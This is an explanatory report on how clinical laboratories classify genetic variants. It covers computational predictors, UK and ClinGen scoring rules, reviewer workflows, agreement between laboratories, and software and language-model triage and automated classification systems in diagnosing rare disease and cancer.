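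The researchers then compared survival between patients with and without a variant in each gene, using 7,965 patients with non-small cell lung cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and 977 from three other centres. They weighted the patients to even out differences in tumour stage, age, smoking history, earlier treatment and other factors. Patients whose tumours had VUS in *KEAP1* or *SMARCA4* that several predictors classified as pathogenic died sooner than patients with no variant in that gene. The added risk was similar to that of known cancer-driving variants, and the pattern held both in New York and at the other centres. VUS that the predictors classified as benign were not linked to this added risk, though CADD, FATHMM and PrimateAI seemed to miss some harmful *KEAP1* variants.

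The older programs did surprisingly well. Tran and colleagues compared the risk of death for carriers of *KEAP1* VUS that a predictor classified as pathogenic with the risk for carriers of those it classified as benign. The ratio was between 1.57 and 1.7 for SIFT and one version of PolyPhen-2, and between 1.32 and 1.43 for a group that included AlphaMissense. SIFT and that version of PolyPhen-2 had resolved the fewest VUS in Toronto, so a predictor's rank on known variants evidently does not hold for every other use.

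A tumour rarely needs two faults in the same growth pathway, so real drivers in one pathway should seldom occur together. As expected, *KEAP1* VUS that the predictors classed as pathogenic seldom appeared alongside known drivers in the same pathway. In *ERBB4* and *IRS2*, however, the variants that AlphaMissense classed as benign also seldom appeared in tumours with known drivers. Tran and colleagues suspect that some of them are drivers that the model missed.

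The survival evidence covers only two genes in one type of cancer, because most other genes had too few carriers to test. It shows that a prediction can help identify patients with a worse outlook, but not whether it can identify those who would benefit from a particular drug, which Tran and colleagues leave to future work. The evidence also does not support using the same scores for inherited variants in these genes, because ClinGen's thresholds and tumour survival data are used for different clinical questions.

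## Who reviews a predicted effect, and in what order?

Researchers often test a predictor against expert classifications, but several people usually contribute to each one, and experts do not always agree. In a typical clinical laboratory, a curator drafts the classification, a second scientist checks it, and a laboratory director or senior scientist signs the report. Staff discuss hard cases with the patient's doctors, preferably before anyone signs.

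The UK is a good worked example because its laboratories share written guidelines. The Association for Clinical Genomic Science (ACGS), a professional body, adopted the ACMG/AMP rules for UK laboratories in 2016 and has since published notes on applying them. *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) updates those notes for use until the new international rules are ready.

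### The curator's draft

The curator sees more of the case than anyone else in the laboratory: the filtered list of variants, the scores and database entries for each, the published literature, and whatever the referring doctor wrote about the patient. Many variants that the software ranks highly do not need a formal classification, and the UK guidelines leave it to the scientist to decide which ones do. This choice probably gets the least checking, because later reviewers mostly see the variants the curator picked.

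The curator can overrule a prediction. Many UK laboratories use REVEL, and the guidelines count a score of 0.7 or more as evidence that a variant is harmful and a score below 0.4 as evidence that it is harmless. But a curator should not use a low score as evidence in a gene where predictors perform poorly. Laboratories told Durkie and colleagues that REVEL does badly in *PKD1*, *DSG2* and genes where an overactive protein causes disease. The cut-offs also differ from ClinGen's, so a REVEL score of 0.35 is evidence of harmlessness in the UK but not evidence either way under ClinGen's thresholds.

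Even the highest prediction score adds only 1 point in the UK, compared with up to 4 under ClinGen's thresholds. The UK limit is lower because of PM2, the code for rarity. ClinGen had proposed cutting PM2 from 2 points to 1, but the ACGS tried the change on a small scale and decided to stay at 2. If a prediction could also add 4 points, a rare variant with a high score would reach 6 points and be classified as likely pathogenic with no evidence from any patient, which Durkie and colleagues wanted to prevent.

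The UK rules also require at least two pieces of evidence to classify a variant as anything other than uncertain, unless it is too common to cause the disease. A variant with a low REVEL score and no other evidence therefore remains a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

Curators are supposed to classify a variant without relying on classifications published by other laboratories, though they may ask for and use another laboratory's evidence. They save the data sources they used so that anyone who later questions the result can retrace it.

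### The second reviewer and the signature

The second reviewer sees the proposed class, the evidence codes and their sources. Some mistakes at this stage are errors in combining the codes into a class. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, 45 Chinese laboratories classified the same small set of variants using the ACMG/AMP rules. In 11 of 335 assessments (3.3%), the evidence codes the laboratory listed did not support the class it chose. PP3 was one of the three codes the laboratories used most.

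A second reviewer can catch errors like these by redoing the sum, but a wrong prediction is harder to notice. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms* describes cases of "false concordance", in which the predictions contradicted the other evidence. A reviewer who weighs the family, population and laboratory evidence before looking at the score probably has a better chance of spotting such a case.

If the curator and the reviewer disagree, they normally go through the evidence together, and the director decides if they cannot settle it. It makes sense to record what changed and why, since the next person to assess the variant may have the same doubt.

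The director or senior scientist who signs the report usually sees a summary of the evidence and the draft text, and can change the class, ask for more evidence or leave a variant out. In the UK, the report gives the class together with the disease and its inheritance pattern. Durkie and colleagues recommend an appendix with the supporting evidence for likely pathogenic variants and for any VUS in the report.

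UK laboratories do not report benign or likely benign variants, or most variants of uncertain significance (VUS). They generally report a VUS only if it already has strong support and a further test could justify reclassifying it as likely pathogenic. They usually do not report a rare missense variant whose main support is a high predictor score, because under the guidelines such evidence is circumstantial unless the patient's features are highly specific. Predictions in the UK therefore have more influence on which variants a laboratory investigates than on which ones it reports to the doctor.

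### The meeting with the treating team

Doctors are responsible for giving the laboratory enough clinical detail to interpret a variant. For a large gene panel or a whole genome, they ideally provide a shortlist of suspected genes or diagnoses and say how likely they think a single-gene cause is. If a disease has formal diagnostic criteria, as Marfan syndrome does, knowing whether the patient meets them helps the laboratory.

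The multidisciplinary team consists of the referring doctor, the laboratory scientist responsible for the case and any other experts they need, and it most often confers by email. The key question for the doctors is whether the patient's clinical phenotype is consistent with the genetic variant identified. If it is, the team considers how strong the evidence is and whether another test could strengthen it. Options include testing the parents or affected relatives, RNA analysis, a scan, a muscle biopsy, and a trial of a treatment that works only for the suspected disease.

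The doctors' answer can change the class, because some evidence codes depend on the patient's features. For the invented two-year-old girl with seizures, a REVEL score of 0.95 counts for 1 point in the UK, and if her variant is absent from gnomAD, that adds 2 more. Confirming that the variant is new in her would add 4 points at full strength, bringing the total to 7, which makes the variant likely pathogenic.

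But the UK guidelines reduce those 4 points for non-specific features such as hers. At 2 points her total would be 5, and at 1 point it would be 4. Her variant would be a VUS at either total.

A description such as "seizures" is therefore not enough. If her doctors can identify a more specific type of epilepsy, for instance from her brain-wave recording, the laboratory may be able to give the new variant more weight. It could not then also add the code for a specific phenotype (PP4), because that would count the same clinical facts twice.

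When PP4 applies on its own, the meeting can agree to raise it from its usual 1 point to 2 or 4. Four points are for findings that would count as a diagnosis even without the genetic result, such as a characteristic enzyme measurement or muscle biopsy.

The team at the meeting can also make an exception to the usual policy of leaving a VUS out of the report. For example, a patient with a rare recessive disease may have one pathogenic variant, one well-supported VUS and an illness that closely matches the disease linked to the gene. The team may report both variants. The second is still classified as a VUS, and the team states in the report what evidence is missing.

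New research, a relative's test or a change in the patient's condition may prompt a laboratory to reassess the variant after the report is signed. If the new class matters for care, the laboratory shares it with the other professionals involved, where feasible contacts the laboratory that originally classified the variant, and puts the new class and its basis in a public database. If a *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* reclassification could affect a decision about preventive surgery, it is documented at a multidisciplinary meeting and the patient's clinical team is told as quickly as possible.

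A variant can also change class because the classification rules have changed. Durkie and colleagues advise caution when a rule change moves a variant between likely pathogenic and uncertain significance, since the next revision could move it back.

### Expert panels and their gene-specific rules

ClinGen's expert panels provide a second layer of review, outside the laboratory. Each panel consists of doctors, laboratory scientists and researchers who know a particular gene or disease. They adapt the ACMG/AMP rules to that gene or disease, test the adapted rules on variants with known effects and submit the rules to ClinGen for approval. The panel then classifies variants by those rules, and ClinVar displays the panel's classifications ahead of those from individual laboratories.

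Gene-specific rules leave a curator fewer things to judge alone. They can specify how common a variant must be before it is too common to cause the disease, which parts of the protein are critical, which predictor to use, and which laboratory experiments count. *Consultation informs strategies for improving the use of functional evidence* collected 19 panels' recommendations on 226 experiments covering more than 45,000 variants. The recommendations were generally limited to smaller-scale experiments and to lower strengths of evidence. Large experiments like those used to test predictors may therefore count for less in a classification than their size suggests.

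Hospital + Healthcare's *New international guidelines for cancer genetic testing released* describes rules for some of the most frequently tested cancer genes. Researchers at QIMR Berghofer, an Australian institute, led the international team of 43 scientists and clinicians who wrote them. Sharon Plon, who co-chairs ClinGen's hereditary cancer work, expects the rules to reduce differences between laboratories.

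Before UK laboratories adopt a panel's rules, the specialist service for the disease assesses whether they suit UK practice. If the rules need changes, all the testing centres have to agree on them, and the ACGS makes the adapted version available to its members. Laboratories in different countries can therefore assess the same variant under slightly different rules, even when a panel has written rules for the gene.

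### Settling conflicting entries

NHS laboratories in England now have to submit their variants to ClinVar, where anyone can see if two laboratories disagree. In May 2021, 194,460 variants had entries from at least two clinical laboratories, and 3.3% of these had a serious conflict, meaning that one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not. Harrison, Austin‐Tse and colleagues (2021) report this figure in *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us* and describe in detail how laboratories can settle such conflicts. Most variants in ClinVar have an entry from only one laboratory, so nobody knows whether a second would agree.

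All of Us, the US research cohort, offers its volunteers results for 59 genes in which a finding can change medical care. Three laboratories issue the reports, and none goes out until they have resolved any conflict over the variant. Before the service began, these three and a fourth laboratory compared everything they had already classified in the 59 genes. At least two of them had classified 11,849 of the same variants, and they disagreed about whether to report 102. They worked through the 102 as follows:

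1. They checked whether everyone was classifying the variant for the same disease, which settled eight conflicts. Variants in *RYR1*, for example, can cause either dangerous reactions to anaesthetics or a recessive muscle disease, and All of Us reports only the first.
2. One laboratory reassessed each of the other 94 variants with current rules and public evidence. It was usually the one with the oldest classification or the one that disagreed with the rest. This settled 40.
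3. For the remaining 54, the first laboratory shared its evidence and reasoning, and the others reassessed the variant in turn until all of them agreed.

In the third step, laboratories' own unpublished patient data helped settle 10 variants, and gene-specific rules from expert panels helped settle 18. For another four, the laboratories had to agree on how to count loss of the gene's function.

In the end they decided to report 44 of the 102 variants. Without this process, the result a volunteer received would have depended on which laboratory handled the sample.

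An earlier project showed that the method works on a larger backlog. In *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG/AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations*, Harrison (2016) reported that four laboratories agreed on 88% of the 6,169 variants they had in common in ClinVar. The laboratories reassessed 232 of the differences and resolved 78% of those that could affect care, which raised overall agreement to 92%.

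Harrison also found that a ClinVar entry does not always show the laboratory's current view. A prediction that conflicts with an entry may therefore conflict with a view the laboratory has since abandoned.

### How far expert reviewers agree

The four All of Us laboratories agreed on whether to report 99.1% of the variants they shared. But the percentage is high because most of these were variants that no laboratory wanted to report. Of the 632 variants that at least one laboratory wanted to report, another laboratory disagreed on 102 (16%).

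Laboratories disagreed much more often about missense variants than about variants predicted to disable the gene completely. Of the 226 missense variants that at least one laboratory considered reportable, they disagreed on 77, about a third. For the gene-disabling variants, they disagreed on 18 of 377, about 5%. These shares come from published counts that cover only 59 well-studied genes. Missense variants are also the kind for which laboratories most need predictors.

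Disagreement is more common in studies where several laboratories classify the same variants. In *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (2016), Laura Amendola, Gail Jarvik and colleagues tested the newly published ACMG/AMP rules. All nine laboratories classified nine variants, and three laboratories classified each of another 90. Every laboratory classified its variants twice, once by its own method and once by the new rules.

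Within a laboratory, the two methods gave the same class for 79% of variants. But the laboratories agreed with one another on only 34%, whichever method they used. After they discussed their differences and reviewed the rules in detail, they agreed on 71%. The new rules alone did not make the laboratories more consistent, but they provided a common framework for finding out why the laboratories disagreed.

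Agreement was higher four years later in *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines* (Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020), in which three laboratories classified each of 158 variants. All three chose the same one of the five classes for 54% of the variants, and 11% had a difference that could affect a patient's care. The rise from 34% in the earlier study cannot all be credited to better rules, because the two studies used different variants, and nine laboratories had to agree on some of those in the earlier study.

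The laboratories then reviewed 54 of the 72 variants on which they had differed and reached agreement on 32. Amendola and colleagues report a final agreement of 84%, which excludes the 18 variants that the laboratories did not review. If those still count as disagreements, the figure is 75%.

Likely pathogenic was the least stable class. Of the variants that one laboratory had submitted as likely pathogenic, 63% were classified as variants of uncertain significance (VUS) by at least one other laboratory, compared with 21% of those submitted as pathogenic. A predictor that gives a middling score to a "likely pathogenic" variant may therefore be no further from the truth than a second expert. Many tests combine the two classes, which hides this difference.

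Part of the reason is that the classes divide a continuous scale, as *Taming the genome*, a commentary on the 2016 comparison, explains. On the points scale, a laboratory that gives a variant 5 points and one that gives it 6 have nearly the same evidence, but the first reports it as a VUS and the second as likely pathogenic.

Laboratories also adapt the ACMG/AMP criteria. In a survey cited in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, 97% said their approach was consistent with the criteria, but only 36% applied them exactly as written.

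Discussion has produced the clearest gains in these studies, partly because it lets laboratories share evidence that others lacked. But agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the classification is right, because people can persuade each other of a mistake.

### The 2026 pilot of the new rules

The pilot of the draft SVC v4.0 rules tested whether more structured instructions produce agreement before any discussion. Biesecker and colleagues chose 30 variants to test particular parts of the rules. Curators at 28 laboratories and research institutions classified them in software built by ClinGen, following flow diagrams that lead to a points total. Each variant received 26 classifications on average. The organisers supplied the evidence, including the disease mechanism, its prevalence and penetrance, and clinical data, so that curators would not disagree because they had found different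 papers.

For 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of the classifications fell into the same one of three groups: pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign. Agreement was below 80% for only one variant. Curators in the pilot were also asked whether they agreed with the class that the rules produced. The table shows some of the results, including those for two missense variants that had only predictive evidence.

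| Test variant | Expected class (points) | Classes from the curators | Curators who disagreed with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missense, predictive data only | Likely pathogenic (+8) | 25 likely pathogenic | 8% |
| Missense, predictive data only | Likely benign (−1) | 26 likely benign | 42% |
| Missense, population data only | Likely benign (−1) | 24 likely benign, 2 VUS | 42% |
| Missense, conflicting data | VUS (0) | 25 VUS, 1 likely benign | 15% |
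| Deletion that shortens the protein | Likely pathogenic (+7) | 16 likely pathogenic, 10 VUS | 12% |

The curators agreed on how to classify each of the two variants that had only predictive data, so the draft rules make the handling of predictions consistent. The UK's minimum of two pieces of evidence would have left the likely benign variant classified as a variant of uncertain significance. Curators accepted the likely pathogenic result much more readily than the likely benign one, which is a little surprising, since a wrong likely pathogenic result can lead to unnecessary treatment.

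The deletion in the last row was the only variant below 80%, and about four in ten curators would have reported it as uncertain. In an earlier round of the pilot with 20 variants, Biesecker and colleagues traced a similar split over one deletion mainly to disagreement over whether known harmful missense variants showed that the missing part of the protein was critical, and over how much weight to give affected patients when the variant was more common than expected. The draft rules had left both points open, and the organisers have been revising them in response to such results.

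These figures are not comparable with the 34% and 54% from the earlier studies, because the pilot measured how consistently people apply the rules to the same facts. In everyday work curators have to find the evidence themselves, and in All of Us unpublished patient data helped settle nearly a fifth of the hardest conflicts. Agreement between laboratories in practice will therefore probably be lower. The organisers planned to adjust the rules and then repeat the same 30 variants in a third phase with a much larger group, which they expected to exceed 100 participants.

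## How much can software decide before, or instead of, a person?

Software decides which variants reach curators, a step called triage, so curators can agree or disagree only about those. In *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, one laboratory's usual pipeline left a median of 121 variants per case to review, and a program that also matched diseases to the child's features left 11. Nobody reviewed the millions of variants that were filtered out.

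Some researchers now want software to go further and assign the class itself to thousands of variants at a time, without a curator considering each one.

### How a filter loses a variant

Talos is an open-source program that re-examines stored sequencing data from undiagnosed patients. The Centre for Population Genomics in Australia, Australian Genomics, the Broad Institute and Microsoft developed it together. According to Microsoft's *Talos* and the program's documentation, Population Genomics' *Talos*, it works roughly like this:

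1. It labels each variant with its frequency in the population and its predicted effect on the protein.
2. It looks up the latest entries in ClinVar and in PanelApp Australia, a public list of genes and the diseases they cause. By default it uses only the genes with the strongest evidence.
3. It applies rules modelled on the ACMG/AMP criteria to pick out variants that a laboratory might report. One of these rules uses AlphaMissense.
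4. It checks whether the remaining variants fit the way the disease is inherited and, if the laboratory supplies them, the patient's features.
5. On later runs, it shows reviewers only the variants whose evidence has changed since the previous run.

The AlphaMissense rule's default cut-off is 0.564, a score that earns no evidence points under ClinGen's thresholds. A cut-off this lenient suits a filter, but since May 2026 laboratories have been able to set their own. A laboratory that raised it to 0.906, the lowest score that earns 2 points, would have fewer variants to read but would probably miss more diagnoses, and it would not notice those it missed.

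A curator sees the variants that software wrongly flags, but a disease-causing variant that it wrongly discards leads to a report with no diagnosis, which is hard to recognize as an error because most patients get one. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports that under 50% of patients are diagnosed by their first exome or genome test. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have a cause it could find, and its filter keeps 90% of those causes. The laboratory reports 360 diagnoses and 640 negative results, 40 of which are misses. If it rechecked 50 of the negative cases from scratch, it would expect to find about three misses.

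Until version 11, released in May 2026, Talos recorded only the variants it returned. It now has a log that gives the reason for every rejection, such as a score below the cut-off, too few sequencing reads or an inheritance pattern that does not fit the family, but a laboratory has to switch the log on and have someone read it.

Published sensitivity figures also do not fully show how much a filter misses, because developers measure it against diagnoses that people have already made. A variant that both the people and the filter missed is not counted. The European project Solve-RD offers a more independent check. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports that systematic reanalysis of stored data diagnosed 441 families, while local experts working separately diagnosed another 103. Without those experts, nearly one in five of the new diagnoses would have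 been missed, and the systematic results alone would not have shown this.

Software can also lose a variant at an earlier stage, when it decides whether a difference in the sequencing data is real or a technical error. In *AVA*, Chin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to make this decision for borderline variants in tumour samples. With the open model Gemma 4 31b, the agents missed an average of 12 of 150 real variants on a public benchmark but about 8 of 28 in patients' RNA data. A simple cut-off, tuned on those same 28 variants and 28 errors, missed only five variants but let through 16 errors, compared with about two for the agents, which were more accurate overall. A laboratory that cares most about misses might still prefer the cut-off, although the agents give a written reason for each rejection, which a specialist can check.

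### Three triage systems

Talos returns a very short list of variants. DiagAI, a commercial system from the French company SeqOne Genomics, returns a longer, ranked list. Ruzicka, Ravel and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization*, tested DiagAI on adults with unexplained kidney disease. In *AIVARI Agent*, Kang, Kim and colleagues describe a system of the same name that uses a language model to judge whether a finding should go in the patient's report.

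| System | Test cases | Sensitivity | What reviewers have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | Critically ill infants and children, sequenced with both parents | 90% | 1.3 variants per family |
| Talos | Families whose earlier tests found nothing, sequenced with both parents | 87% (47 of 54) | 1.3 variants per family |
| DiagAI, with the patient's symptoms | 196 diagnosed adults with kidney disease | 94.9% | 12 variants per patient |
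| DiagAI, without symptoms | The same 196 | 90.8% | 9 variants per patient |
| AIVARI Agent | 300 clinical cases | 90.5% | Flagged findings, about a third of them correct |

These rows cannot be used to rank the systems, because the patients and the definitions of sensitivity differ. For Talos, sensitivity covers only "in-scope" diagnoses. The program does not look for new disease genes, repeated stretches of DNA, variants present in only some of the patient's cells, or variants outside the regions that laboratories normally report, so its share of all diagnoses would be lower than 90%.

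Most of the in-scope diagnoses that Talos missed resulted from keeping its list short. These were typically variants in recessive genes that had no supporting entry in ClinVar. Human analysts had classified them by establishing that the child's two variants lay on different copies of the gene, or from laboratory experiments. Exomiser, an older and widely used ranking program, matched Talos when reviewers read its entire list, but Talos did significantly better when they read only the top five. The two programs also found different variants, which is a good reason to run both.

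The larger test of Talos covered 4,735 people who were still undiagnosed after earlier testing. It led to 241 diagnoses in 238 of them, and accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Newly discovered links between genes and diseases accounted for 32% of the diagnoses, and new evidence on particular variants accounted for 22%.

The other 45% came from better filtering and analysis. In some of those cases the original analysis had not examined that type of variant, and in others the phenotype filter was too narrow. Over 100 people therefore had a diagnosis that could have been found in their stored data, but their negative reports looked the same as other negative reports.

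Reanalysis of this kind adds little work once it is running. Over 29 monthly runs, 92% of the diagnoses came from a group's first run, and later runs gave reviewers about one new variant per 200 patients. On average, new knowledge led to a diagnosis 32 days after it became public. The first run takes the most work, and the figure of 1.3 variants probably understates it, because that figure comes from families in which both parents were sequenced. Most of the 4,735 patients were sequenced alone, which makes it harder to rule out variants by inheritance.

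*Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* lists open questions, including who is responsible for reinterpreting old results and for contacting families again.

### What DiagAI left out

DiagAI uses a model called UP2, trained on 2.6 million ClinVar variants, to score each variant from 74 features. A second program scores how well the gene matches the patient's symptoms, and a set of rules then adjusts the combined result for inheritance and sequencing quality. The top-ranked variant was the correct diagnosis in 74% of cases when the ranking included symptoms and 42% when it did not.

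A missense score would be a poor substitute for all this. Ruzicka and colleagues took 62 disease-causing missense variants that were not in ClinVar and ranked each among its patient's other variants by score alone. REVEL ranked the disease-causing variant in the top ten for 32% of patients and in the top 100 for 61%. AlphaMissense did so for 2% and 19%. UP2 was slightly worse than REVEL for the top ten but reached 87% for the top 100. AlphaMissense also rated at least seven of the 62 as benign, so discarding the variants it rated benign would have missed more than a tenth of these diagnoses.

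With symptoms included, ten of the 196 causal variants were missing from DiagAI's shortlists. One variant occurred in two patients, so there were nine distinct ones:

| Reason for the miss | Genes |
|---|---|
| ClinVar listed the variant as benign | *HNF1A*, *CFI*, *PODXL*, *ABCC6* |
| ClinVar listed it as benign when UP2 was trained, and now lists it as pathogenic | *COL4A4* |
| ClinVar listed it as a VUS | *CUBN* (two patients), *NPHP3* |
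| The sequencing quality filter removed it | *PKD2* |
| The gene is recessive and the software found only one variant | *NPHS2* |

Seven of the nine misses trace to ClinVar labels. UP2 relies heavily on these labels. For 72 of the 85 causal variants that ClinVar already listed, the counts of pathogenic and benign submissions influenced the score more than anything else. When ClinVar is wrong or out of date, DiagAI tends to hide the variant from the reviewer who might have corrected the entry. Not all nine misses are clear errors, since doctors often treat the *CFI* variant as a risk factor rather than the cause of a disease.

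The 94.9% figure also doesn't cover the other 770 patients in the study, for whom geneticists had found no diagnosis. If their shortlists were as long as the others, reviewers would read about 11,600 variants to reach 186 diagnoses, or roughly 62 per diagnosis, which is still far fewer than reading every variant. Ruzicka and colleagues, several of whom work for SeqOne, do not suggest removing the reviewer. They say the software automatically detects under 60% of diagnosed cases, and they want it tested in children and in other specialties.

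### Language models as triage

AIVARI Agent starts from the genes that passed earlier filtering. The language model investigates each gene once, looking up evidence as it goes, and assesses all the diseases linked to that gene together. The 300 cases produced 6,460 gene-disease pairs, about 22 per case.

Kang and colleagues measured sensitivity on groups of these pairings. Of the groups the agent dismissed, 93.3% had nothing to report, and about one in 15 contained a reportable finding. On 235 of the cases, the agent's sensitivity was 33 percentage points higher than that of a pipeline already in use, with the largest gain on inconclusive findings. About two in three of the individual findings the agent flagged were wrong, which is tolerable only if a curator reads them all.

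OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tried a general-purpose model, o3 Deep Research, on 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. For each case, the model received the patient's features in standard terms, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a filtered table of variants with their rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar class and signal quality across the family. The team asked it for the most plausible genetic explanation, with its reasoning and supporting literature. At least two people reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP rules, and a finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it.

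The team first tested the model on solved cases, running it twice on each. It gave the right answer both times for 48 of 51 patients with various rare diseases and for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the same cases to refine the model's instructions.

The 376 unsolved cases yielded 18 diagnoses, or 4.8%. The rate was 10% among children with neurodevelopmental conditions and 1% among children who had died suddenly without explanation, many of whom may not have had a single-gene disease. Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the team's records. The other 11 were new, about 3% of the cases. The seven are still useful evidence because neither the team nor the model had access to the earlier diagnoses.

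A quality filter could easily have removed the evidence for one of the new leads. In a child with early psychosis, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion, which the variant table had not listed.

The study shows that the model can find diagnoses that experts missed. The model can't be compared with Talos on workload, because the researchers did not measure how many wrong candidates the reviewers had to work through or whether the model saved them time. The reviewers also saw the model's confidence in each answer. OpenAI says this helped them focus on the most promising candidates, but they may have given less attention to correct answers with low confidence. OpenAI states that the study is not evidence that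 anyone should use its models to diagnose disease, and that the study did not test its newer models.

### Classifying thousands of variants at once

In all of these systems a person still decides the class. Tejura and colleagues, members of a US research consortium, tested classification without a person deciding, because the backlog is so large. Over 90% of missense variants found in about 4,000 disease genes are VUS, and laboratories keep finding more. Much of the evidence that would resolve them, such as family studies, depends on finding the right patients. Scientists can run experiments and predictors on nearly every possible variant in advance, without finding those patients first. An experiment that covers every variant in a gene also helps patients of all ancestries, including groups that now receive more VUS than others.

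Researchers assembled experimental results for 255,354 variants in 40 genes, including new measurements for ten of the genes. Some experiments measured how much of the altered protein remained in a cell. Others edited the gene in human cells and recorded whether the cells thrived. Software converted each result into evidence points by comparing it with results for variants of known effect, then added points for the variant's REVEL score, using gene-specific thresholds for the eight genes that had them.

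Tejura and colleagues left out variants with conflicting experimental results and those likely to disrupt splicing. They classified the rest by total score on the usual points scale. Some of the figures below were calculated by subtraction.

| Variants | Number | Benign or likely benign | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS in ClinVar | 16,115 | 11,184 (69%) | 951 (6%) | 3,980 (25%) |
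| Seen in gnomAD | 24,992 | 16,409 (66%) | 1,208 (5%) | 7,375 (30%) |
| Not yet seen in anyone | 90,530 | 48,773 (54%) | 7,568 (8%) | 34,189 (38%) |

The workflow reclassified 12,135 variants of uncertain significance, or 75%. In Toronto, applying ClinGen's thresholds for predictors had reclassified only about 5%. Most of the difference comes from the experimental evidence. Every variant classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic had it, and 18% of them had no other evidence. The points scale also helped, because a variant needs only one point to be classified as likely benign.

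Tejura and colleagues call the last row "preclassification". When a laboratory finds one of these variants in a patient, the variant would already have a class, whereas at present it would usually start as a VUS.

The method was tested on 10,228 variants that ClinVar already classified as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. It agreed with ClinVar on 69%, moved 30% to uncertain, and contradicted ClinVar on 67 variants (0.66%). The older, accepted calibration methods did worse, contradicting ClinVar on 0.95% and moving 39% to uncertain. When MutPred2 or AlphaMissense replaced REVEL in the new method, it contradicted ClinVar on 0.69% and 1.14% of variants, respectively. In the All of Us cohort, people with variants that had at least one point towards harm had higher rates of cancer for variants in ten cancer genes, and higher rates of long QT syndrome, hearing loss and inherited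 diabetes for variants in one gene each.

This is a strong case because a "likely" classification allows up to a 10% chance of error, and the method's error rate was well below that on variants with known answers. The method is also more consistent than laboratories, which often disagree with each other about missense variants.

### How many of the 12,135 would be wrong?

The denominator of the 0.66% figure includes about 3,080 variants that the method left uncertain and therefore could not get wrong. The method contradicted ClinVar on 67 of the 7,152 variants it did classify, or 0.94%. If about 1% of the 12,135 newly resolved VUS are wrong, about 120 results would be affected, and each could affect several families.

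In the test, 62 of the 67 errors were variants classified as harmful in ClinVar but as benign by the method. *TP53*, a gene in which harmful variants cause a severe inherited cancer risk, had the most errors, with ten.

The 1% figure may not hold for VUS. Variants with a clear class in ClinVar tend to be easier to classify, while a VUS may be uncertain because its effect is moderate or the evidence conflicts. Tejura and colleagues ran a second test on variants classified by ClinGen's expert panels, after removing all experimental and predictive evidence. Only 194 variants still had enough other evidence to keep their class. The method contradicted the panels on 2.23% of them, or about four variants.

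That rate is three times higher, but the mix of variants alone might explain the difference, since 175 of the 194 were pathogenic and nearly all of the method's errors in the larger test were on pathogenic variants. These variants were also easy in one respect, because doctors and families had supplied enough evidence to classify them without an experiment.

The mix of variants could also reduce the number of errors, because most VUS are harmless. If 10% of the 16,115 are harmful, that is about 1,600 variants. If the method calls 2% of harmful variants benign, roughly as it did in the ClinGen test, about 32 patients' variants would be wrongly called benign. If VUS are harder to classify and the rate is 10%, the number would be about 160. A better test would run the method on variants that were VUS several years ago and have since been classified using evidence from new patients or families.

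The evidence behind some of the benign results is thin. For 922 variants it was only a REVEL score, which the 2015 rules do not allow, and for another 3,039 it was only one kind of experimental evidence. UK laboratories, which require two pieces of evidence, would leave most of these 3,961 as VUS. About 5% of the benign results rested on one source and a single point. On the points scale, such a variant still has a 5% chance of being harmful. Tejura and colleagues go further and say that many of these classifications will be incorrect, because a source that gives such weak evidence would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants. They advise caution with these results.

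A single experiment may also measure a property that the variant doesn't affect. In a separate part of the study, the consortium tested variants in 30 genes for changes in the protein's amount, its location in the cell and its binding to other proteins. The tests detected faults in known pathogenic variants in only 67% of the genes, and in 40% of the genes only one of the three tests detected them. The classification method also does not account for how a disease is inherited, and the accuracy tests did not separate loss of function from gain of function.

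### The missing patient

The method doesn't use information about the patient. The ACMG/AMP rules count some of that information as evidence for the variant's class, not just as something for the doctor to compare with the class afterwards. Suppose a child with developmental delay has a missense variant in *CTCF*, which is one of the 40 genes and is linked to developmental delay and autism. The experiment and REVEL together give −1 point, so the method calls the variant likely benign. If neither parent has the variant, that alone could add 2 points under the 2015 rules, which would raise the total to 1 and make the variant a VUS.

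The doctor may never make the comparison, because laboratories generally leave likely benign variants out of their reports. A variant wrongly classed as likely benign therefore has the same effect on the child's family as one missed in triage.

Leaving variants unresolved also does harm, because an uncertain result causes worry and cannot guide treatment. If 1% of the 951 classifications on the pathogenic side are wrong, about 940 are right, and carriers of those variants could be offered screening they are not getting now. Their relatives could be tested as well. The 11,184 benign results would spare many families years of uncertainty.

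Doctors should not act on a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), so calling a harmful one benign often makes no immediate difference to care, but it makes people less likely to look at the variant again. Calling a harmless variant pathogenic can lead to needless surgery, and can falsely reassure relatives who do not carry it while the real cause goes unfound.

A sensible compromise would be to accept the software's benign results without review where the experiment and the predictor agree, and to keep those that rest on a single weak source as VUS. Curators could then check all 951 variants on the pathogenic side, about 24 per gene, and the 698 unresolved variants with 4 or 5 points, which one more piece of evidence might resolve. That comes to 1,649 variants, about a tenth of the original 16,115. Tejura and colleagues do not propose this compromise, but they want experts, including ClinGen's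 panels, to vet the new calibration methods further.

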